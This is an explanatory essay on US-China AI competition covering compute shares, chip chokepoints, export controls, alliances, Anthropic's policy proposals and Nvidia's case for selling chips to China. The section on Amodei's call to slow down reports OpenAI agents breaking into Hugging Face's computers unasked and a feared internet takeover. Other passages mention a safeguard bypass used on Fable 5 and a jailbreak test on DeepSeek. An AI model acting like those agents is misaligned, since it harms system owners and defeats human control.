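# Whether defensive security and alliance-building change the balance in AI competition

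## What states compete over in AI, and the tools they use

States compete over who builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, who owns the computers that run them, and, increasingly, who sells and uses the systems. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, but both need products from firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

Governments competing in AI guard their own models and research, stop rivals from buying chips and machinery, and form coalitions with friendly states. People disagree about whether these measures change the balance, partly over facts and partly because they use "balance" to mean four different things.

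### What "the balance" can mean

Most headlines concern the quality of the best models, called frontier models. Researchers compare models by their scores on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, uses an index that pools more than 50 benchmarks. Every model that has set a new high on the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by three to fourteen months, a lag known as the capability gap.

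The balance is more lopsided in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware and models, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), also by Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Google alone held about a quarter, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the power of one Nvidia H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier survey of very large machines, put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at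 15%. China's share therefore ranges from about 5% to 15% depending on what is counted, and the American lead is large on every measure.

Domestic adoption is a third area of competition. China's cabinet, the State Council, wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague and hard to quantify, which seems fair, but the targets do show that Beijing wants AI used widely. There is a respectable argument for that goal. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) compared AI with electricity. They argued that a country gains from such a technology mainly by spreading it through many industries, and that this took decades with earlier technologies of this type.

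States also compete for the world AI market. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor measure of how widely Chinese models are used, because the best-known ones are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. According to Goujon and colleagues, even American companies now use cheap open-weight models for routine tasks and reserve expensive frontier models for hard ones.

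A government can change one of these quantities without changing another. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, illustrates this with a factory analogy. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make that product in volume or try many new designs, and its unit costs stay high. Similarly, a country short of chips can concentrate them on one training run and get a competitive model, but then lack the chips to serve that model to hundreds of millions of people.

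American firms spent five times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. As this spending gap widened, Goujon and colleagues report, Chinese developers narrowed the gap in model quality, partly through better algorithms and partly through smuggling, loopholes and training on the outputs of American models.

The same policy can also help a rival in one area and hurt it in another. According to the same study, US chip controls pushed China towards cheap, efficient open-weight models, which many foreign buyers want. The controls may therefore raise China's share of world AI use even as they widen the gap in compute. Within China, the compute shortage makes Beijing's adoption targets harder to meet, because those targets depend on the huge data-centre capacity that AI agents need for long tasks.

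### The supply chain and its chokepoints

AI models depend on a long manufacturing chain that is unusually concentrated. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in chip production where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. A step that few firms or countries can perform is a chokepoint because they can withhold its product. Ding and Dafoe add that the product must also be essential and hard to replace. They give the example of nitrate in the First World War, which Germany needed for explosives and bought from Chile until the British navy blocked the route.

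The AI chip supply chain starts with design, which American companies dominate. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to others, while Google and Amazon design their own. Their engineers use specialised design software, mostly from American firms such as Synopsys. Germany's Siemens is the main European supplier.

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finer the pattern, the more computing a chip can do. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on these machines. Japan supplies other critical machinery and the ultra-pure materials, including the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. China is quickly building up its own toolmakers, but foreign suppliers still had about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment in mid-2026.

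The factories that use these machines are mainly in Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors. The industry labels generations of manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. China's Huawei and SMIC can produce chips at 7 nanometres. TSMC's capacity at more advanced generations is more than eleven times their 7-nanometre capacity, according to Goujon and colleagues, and TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their production to 2 nanometres and below.

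A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85% of this market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory may be China's tightest constraint. Goujon and colleagues calculate that Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, but finishing the chips requires memory that China can no longer import, and the Chinese firm CXMT has not yet shown that it can mass-produce a substitute. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the delicate step that joins processor and memory.

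Once chips are ready to go into data centres, China has an advantage because it has plenty of electricity. By 2030 it could power the equivalent of 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the projected US figure. Chinese chips use about two and a half times as much energy for the same work, so using them would reduce the equivalent capacity to roughly 110 gigawatts. That would still match American capacity if China had enough chips. The United States has the advantage in ownership. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from firms like these.

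Training in a data centre produces the model weights, a file of learned numbers that constitutes the model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Weights are an unusual chokepoint because a thief can copy them over a network, which is impossible with a lithography machine, and because nobody can withhold them once the developer has published them.

Most users never hold the weights of a frontier model. They send requests over the internet to a data centre that runs it, or they rent chips there to run their own software. A provider can cut off this access overnight. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users on export-control grounds, days after launch, because someone had discovered a way around its safety limits. Goujon and colleagues describe a backlash from industry and from middle-sized powers, which saw how easily they could lose a service they relied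 on. Providing access also carries a risk for the provider, because a rival developer can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

China's strongest chokepoints are in the raw materials that the whole AI supply chain depends on. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for robots, cars and chipmaking machines. It also produces about 79% of the germanium used in the fibre-optic cable that AI data centres need in large quantities. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open.

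The United States holds less of the chip supply chain than Americans debating the subject tend to assume. Goujon and colleagues score each bloc's market share in chipmaking equipment, materials and fabrication on a scale from 0 to 4. The United States gets 0.7, China 0.6, and America's partners together 2.5. Including chip design would raise the American score, but the United States still needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate if it wants to withhold the physical means of making chips.

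### Three kinds of tool

Defensive security protects a state's own models, research secrets and networks without taking anything from a rival. *Export License Exception Expanded*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an American programme that lets data centres in certain countries receive advanced chips under a general authorisation, without a licence for each order, if they first meet strict standards of physical and cyber security. The standards protect any models held in the data centres, but the programme works only because Washington can refuse access to American chips.

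Denial means withholding chips, tools or models to slow a rival, usually through export controls, which require a government licence before an item goes to certain countries or buyers. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers these controls, added high-bandwidth memory to the list. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that month, but Epoch AI found that the new controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Washington can restrict a Korean company's sales because the foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The Bureau said its new rules of this type were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain destinations.

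The third tool is alliance-building. States can align their controls, as the Netherlands and Japan did with the United States on chipmaking equipment. They can organise supply chains together, which is the aim of Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration that the United States and a group of partners launched in December 2025. They can also share access to models. The White House has begun to set terms on which trusted partners may use the AI systems most capable of cyberattack.

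Denial and alliance-building are hard to separate in practice, for a reason that Ding and Dafoe identified before the main export controls existed. American firms held around half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. If the United States alone stopped them from selling to China, it could give up a commercial advantage, because European and Japanese competitors could take the orders and the revenue that pays for the next generation of machines.

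### Defensive to one side, offensive to the other

American officials present export controls as protection. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) describes the chips covered by the October 2023 rules as "critical for military advantage". Officials described a further rule in January 2025 as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious actors. Their reasoning is that a chip used to train a shopping assistant can also train a military model, and that withholding chips is safer because nobody can monitor every one after delivery.

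The American licence requirement for AI chips applies to China as a whole, so it stops companies building shopping assistants as well as weapons laboratories. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that American policy aims to limit the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. Chinese developers name the shortage of compute as their main handicap. Beijing's conduct suggests that it does not regard the controls as purely defensive. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 in response to them. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for magnets made anywhere in the world that contain as little as 0.1% of two rare earths from China, then postponed the requirements for a year as part of a trade truce.

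Goujon and colleagues describe control over supplies differently depending on which side has it. They write of China's "chokehold" over raw materials and the need to deter Beijing from "weaponizing" it, but call the Western hold on chipmaking tools a "foundational tech stack advantage".

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this pattern in international relations. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, even if it means them no harm. The others respond, and everyone may end up worse off. Jervis draws his cases from military history. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and before the First World War its foreign secretary argued that this fleet threatened Germany far less than a strong German fleet would threaten Britain. But the Germans saw that in any quarrel the British navy could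 seize their colonies and trade.

According to Jervis, how severe the dilemma is depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive measures look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and arms races are likely | The dilemma remains but is milder, and states can often find policies that suit both |
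| **Defensive and offensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

Jervis argued that an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between defensive and offensive measures nearly abolishes it. Peaceful states can then recognise one another by what they build, get early warning of aggressive states, and agree to ban offensive measures.

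People have long disputed whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis granted that many cases are impossible to classify, but proposed that a measure is purely defensive if it keeps the enemy out of one's own territory and cannot be used to enter theirs. Fortifications meet this test, but they can still support aggression because a state protected by them is freer to attack elsewhere. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister said that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their policies once German fortifications kept France out.

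Jervis was writing about guns and ships, so applying his test to AI takes some judgement. Securing model weights and a laboratory's network most resembles building a fort, since the rival loses only the chance to steal. Withholding chips fails the test because its intended effect is entirely within the rival's economy. The models being protected are harder to classify, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. Beijing could therefore accept that American security measures are purely protective and still worry about the models they protect. Jervis also argued that a state that becomes safe by being far more powerful than the rest does not escape the security dilemma, since its safety gives it a base from which to exploit others.

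It can also be unclear whether a coalition is defensive. Jervis argues from history that alliances of near-equals usually defend the existing order, because fear holds them together better than hope of gain, and that most big campaigns of expansion came from one dominant power. Pax Silica's members are very unequal in power, and the Elcano Royal Institute describes the United States as the arbiter of who gets access. Chinese officials would have some grounds for seeing the coalition as a tool of American policy, while Dutch or Korean officials would have some grounds for seeing it as protection.

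### US policy from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed loopholes and covered more countries. Nvidia had been selling China slightly modified chips that fell outside the first rule.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips with controls on some model weights.
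- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: the United States and its partners launched Pax Silica. In the same month Washington authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.
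- November 2026: a new rule, in force from 19 November, extended controls to data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. It also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, Morrison Foerster reported.

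## The case for combining security, export controls and alliances to keep a lead

Between 2022 and 2026 Washington tightened its chip controls, loosened some of them and tightened others. Some people in the AI industry and in universities think the United States and its allies could hold a lasting lead if they were more consistent: secure the laboratories, enforce the export controls and give more countries a reason to join. In its strongest form, their case goes like this:

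1. AI will soon shift military and political power.
2. It matters which countries have the strongest systems first, and for how long.
3. The American lead rests mostly on compute, and China cannot make enough of its own because the United States and its allies hold the chokepoints.
4. Chinese developers stay close through a few known leaks: smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad, distillation and espionage.
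5. Governments can close these leaks, and a coalition that shares the benefits of AI will help to keep them closed, so the lead will last.

The fullest recent statement of this view is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic cites its own Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, as evidence that AI already matters militarily. Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects AI to strengthen authoritarian governments' control over their own people, because surveillance and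 repression have always needed many human enforcers, and AI could do much of their work.

A short lead may not help much. Anton Leicht said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if open-weight models steadily trailed the best American ones by four months, the Americans would be "on a clock for every defensive operation", because every terrorist group and hostile state would have the same capability four months later.

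### Secrets or chips

Supporters of the strategy disagree about what most needs protecting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it was knowledge. He said laboratories had to guard their model weights and their algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that let a developer get a better model from the same chips.

His argument for protecting the secrets first rests partly on rough estimates. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Two years of such progress are therefore worth about ten times as much compute, and four years about a hundred times. He guessed that export controls had roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories. If these estimates are right, an American laboratory that lets one year of research leak cancels out the advantage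 gained from the controls.

Research secrets also need protection earlier than model weights do. Aschenbrenner thought stealing the weights of a 2024 model would have helped China little, but researchers were already working out the methods for much stronger systems. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could set copies of it to work on a successor and the American lead would vanish.

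Aschenbrenner thought companies could defend themselves against ordinary industrial espionage. Trading firms manage it, even though an employee could give away their most valuable ideas in an hour's conversation. He believed that keeping out a determined Chinese intelligence service would take government help. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would have security clearances and work in sealed rooms, and several people would have to approve code before anyone ran it.

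All this would slow research. Aschenbrenner answered that a 10% slowdown might hurt one laboratory against its American competitors, but that the country would do better to keep 90% of its speed as an advantage over China than to have everything stolen and keep none. That comparison is somewhat too simple, because a rival that steals only some of the secrets leaves the victim with some advantage. But he was right that no company wants to go first, and Belfield (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The strictest security would make it harder to hire and keep staff, so companies are unlikely to adopt it unless their government requires it of their competitors too.

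Anthropic considers chips the most important factor in the competition. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the country with more chips should also make more discoveries. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research. Even distillation needs chips, because a laboratory has to train its own model on the answers it collects from another.

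Anthropic also rejects the common worry that export controls will push China into building its own chip industry, because Beijing launched its main industrial programmes years before the controls. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for withholding chips on the grounds that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI would probably arrive within those years. He wrote that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" at such a time (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

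Aschenbrenner thought China might build more data-centre capacity than the United States. So far China has the electricity but not the chips, which supports Anthropic's emphasis on chips. But Aschenbrenner's warning about theft still stands, because a country short of chips gains even more from stealing a method that saves compute.

### What the allies would get

Amodei proposed a coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his entente strategy, democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. They would secure their supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition. Amodei hoped that as more countries accepted, the remaining rivals would find it better to take the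 same offer than to keep competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the plan, wrote in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that RAND also used the word "entente", while others privately preferred "hegemony".

Anthropic's 2026 paper treats the wider world mainly as a market. It recommends that Washington promote exports of American chips and models, partly to keep Chinese suppliers from establishing themselves first. It attributes much of the lead in compute to Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies, and its plan depends on their governments' help to close the gaps in controls on chipmaking tools. It does not propose giving those governments a formal say in how the United States uses the lead.

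Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a US-led public-private partnership that would make the allies co-owners. Allied governments and companies would jointly pay for the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter jet programme. Countries joined it in tiers based on how much they paid, and their tier determined how much technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how early they got the aircraft. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Washington would probably make the final decisions, but allies would have a right to information or consultation and could always leave.

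Belfield compared this partnership with projects run by private companies or by one government, ranking each on seven qualities. He put the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It came second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. Belfield makes clear that these rankings are his own judgements. The F-35 is also notorious for delays and overspending.

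Sharing the cost was one of his main reasons for including allies. He expected that by 2030 a frontier cluster might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could risk. That reason looks weaker now, because Google alone had already bought an estimated five million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 without a treaty.

His other reason has held up better. The United States needs allied countries because they make most of the machinery and chips. If Washington shut them out, they could in principle combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy in a project of their own. Belfield doubted that they would, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. But withholding their contribution would by itself slow an American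 project relative to a Chinese one.

### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It said the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted promptly, and contrasted this with a future in which governments fail to act.

| | Governments act | Governments do not act |
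|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | They stop smuggling, close off foreign data centres, curb distillation and promote American exports | Loopholes remain and Washington loosens chip controls |
| **Capability gap** | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| **Compute** | China's chipmakers stay years behind and the gap widens | China makes up for weak production with smuggled, licensed and rented American chips |
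| **World market** | Chinese AI firms compete mainly in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| **Cyber conflict** | AI helps democracies to keep Chinese hackers out | Chinese hackers gain more access to infrastructure in most countries |

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It also leaves out two possible outcomes. China might catch up even if governments close the loopholes, through its own chips or its own ideas. Or it could fall behind even if the loopholes stay open, because American companies have so much more money. Estimating how much difference the policy makes would require knowing how likely these outcomes are.

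US policy has so far been mixed. Washington authorised H200 sales in December 2025, which is the kind of loosening Anthropic warns about, but the November 2026 rule on remote access addresses one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that a large enough lead will sustain itself. Anthropic describes a cycle in which "the lead strengthens the coalition, the coalition strengthens the lead". Countries want to be on good terms with whoever has the best AI. As they join the coalition, American developers gain customers, and the coalition gains more influence over global AI rules. Talented researchers move to where the best models are. The extra revenue and talent go into the next generation of models, which makes joining even more attractive.

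This political cycle is separate from the technical one, in which compute leads to better algorithms and AI helps build its successors. Companies can run the technical cycle by themselves as long as they can get chips, but the political cycle depends on choices by foreign governments. A larger American lead could affect those choices either way, because it makes American technology more valuable but also makes dependence on Washington more worrying. The backlash after Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model in 2026 showed that worry.

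Anthropic is also vague about how a larger coalition would extend the lead. More customers would bring in money, but American companies already spend about ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, so money may not be their main constraint. New members would probably extend the lead more by applying the same export controls, especially if they make chipmaking tools or host large data centres.

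### Room for safety, and leverage over Beijing

Supporters want a lead partly because it would give them more time. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, but one or two months would leave none. Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese models are close behind, developers will feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

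It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that American developers were doing more to prevent misuse, but they do not show whether those developers would use a longer lead to work on safety.

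They might not, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China does not relieve that pressure. Someone has to stop them from using the whole lead to race each other. Belfield proposed moving frontier training into a single joint project, and Amodei later turned to rules that would bind every company.

A lead is also supposed to give Washington bargaining power. Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, and that the advantage would also help win cooperation on trade and AI governance. It does not say what Washington would offer in return. Under the 2024 entente plan, rivals that gave up competing would receive a share of AI's benefits, though Beijing might see little difference between accepting those terms and surrendering.

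Belfield considered how a state might respond once it knew it could not win. It could accept American dominance, negotiate, or try coercion, from sanctions and cyberattacks up to military strikes. He argued that including allies in a joint project would make negotiation more likely. An American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with a dozen governments and companies involved, and the project would produce safety assessments that it could partly share with Beijing.

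The United States and China have begun some cooperation on AI even though neither has a commanding lead. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. This is modest evidence that the two governments can make at least small agreements while the gap between them is still measured in months.

### Amodei's turn to slowing down

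Amodei's 2024 plan called for scaling up quickly, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

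His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some of these agreements might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance.

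Amodei's rule is that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, as summarised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply to his essay. In the essay, Amodei also agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

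The lead is now meant, at least in part, to give developers time to be cautious. If American developers are nine months ahead and take six extra months to test and secure their next models, their lead falls to three months unless Chinese developers also slow down. That would leave little time for similar precautions the following year.

Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. In May, Anthropic had estimated the American lead over China at several months. If that estimate is right, the United States cannot slow down for that long by itself without losing its lead. Either the lead must first grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or China must slow down too, through an agreement or because it lacks chips. This explains why Amodei still wants strict export controls alongside the slowdown. He wrote that coordinated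 pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but that can be true only if something also holds China back.

Slower progress in American models might shrink the American lead less if Chinese laboratories rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says. A laboratory that learns by copying American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. It could still catch up, but it would have to rely more on its own research to pull ahead.

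In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pace the frontier as a whole. He described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not get there first. On 7 December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei sounds more open to a pause here than in November, but he had expected that condition to be very hard to meet.

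Others who want America to lead reject giving up any of its lead. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and favours minimal regulation to preserve American dominance, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation stops them from selling cheap imitations of its models, and export promotion brings it customers. Rules that slow every developer can also favour whoever is ahead when they take effect. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion potential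 market. He did not think Amodei should decide how the industry slows down.

Some of Anthropic's proposals would disadvantage the company, since embedded evaluators can report its failures and strict limits on access rule out Chinese customers. But its paper includes nothing like Belfield's plan to merge private frontier projects into a public partnership, which would threaten the company's independence. Readers can check the paper's claims about Chinese safety testing and chip production against outside sources. The 12 to 24 month lead and the self-reinforcing coalition are Anthropic's own projections, and these claims most need independent support.

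## The case for selling AI technology widely instead of withholding it

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also wants the United States to lead in AI, but he thinks it should do so by selling its technology widely. Two arguments support this view, and people often conflate them. The first is that the United States keeps its hold on the industry as long as the whole world, including China, builds AI on American chips and software, so market share is the lead that matters. The second is that withholding the technology backfires, because it pushes China to make its own chips and reduces American companies' revenue and influence.

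Nvidia would profit from this policy, much as Anthropic would profit from its own proposals. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But people outside the chip industry make similar arguments, so Huang's motives are not enough reason to reject them.

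### Market share as the lead

Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software for its own chips, so switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Each developer who learns CUDA makes Nvidia's chips slightly more useful to other developers, who then have more code to borrow and more engineers to hire.

Huang worries that restrictions could hand Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei could then spend its Chinese profits on better chips and sell those abroad. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

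In 2025 this view had strong support in the White House. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) names David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, as leader of the camp that saw export controls mostly as lost earnings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the layers of chips, data centres, models and applications that make up an AI system.

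It is unclear how Washington would use this dependence. It could settle for the revenue and the influence over technical standards. It could also threaten to cut China off, but dependence gives the most leverage when the buyer doesn't expect it to be used that way. Lutnick had announced the strategy on television, which gave China a reason to start looking for another supplier early.

### The cost of denial

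Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes the second argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He estimates that export controls cost Nvidia, AMD, ASML, Samsung and many other companies hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and he expects smaller research budgets to hurt these companies for a decade. He also counts the cost of China's retaliation with minerals and rare earths. He thinks the controls add little security, because the companies developing China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links.

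*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, makes a narrower case. It accepts that controls limit Chinese computing power but says that developers adapt by designing more efficient models and using memory better. It also criticizes repeated changes in US policy, which make planning hard for Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers and give friendly governments a reason not to rely on American technology.

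Chatham House wants more layers of control, though, and does not conclude that the United States should sell freely. It proposes limits on very large training runs, checks on who rents computing power, and restrictions on who can query the strongest models and how much. Its argument is therefore against relying on chip controls alone and does not really support Huang's position.

The two arguments also conflict. If China can replace American chips quickly, selling to it creates little lasting dependence, but if replacing them would take many years, withholding them does China real damage in the meantime. Both arguments hold only in a middle case, where Chinese companies could build a good alternative but would not bother as long as they could buy from Nvidia, and Beijing would let them make that choice. Washington has since tried selling chips to China twice.

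### What Washington approved and what China bought

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with the US export limits of the time. The chip is weak for training models but useful for running them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it, which stopped sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

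Huang lobbied Trump in person, and the administration reversed itself in July. In August, according to Fortune (2025), it said Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds, but Nvidia said later that month that Washington had not yet published a rule to that effect. Fortune also reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if the politics allowed.

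Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese officials because it reminded them of the nineteenth-century opium trade. According to Phenomenal World, the officials steered developers away from the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. By late October 2025 Nvidia had sold about $50 million of H20s under the new licences, or 1% of what Kress had hoped for in a single quarter.

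Trump approved the sale of the H200, a much stronger chip, to selected Chinese customers in December 2025, and the Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review in January. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the U.S. government could collect a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

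By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that in August ByteDance and Tencent each had about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington allowed them. Beijing was now the obstacle, because it issued import licences case by case and told companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland to leave room there for Chinese chipmakers.

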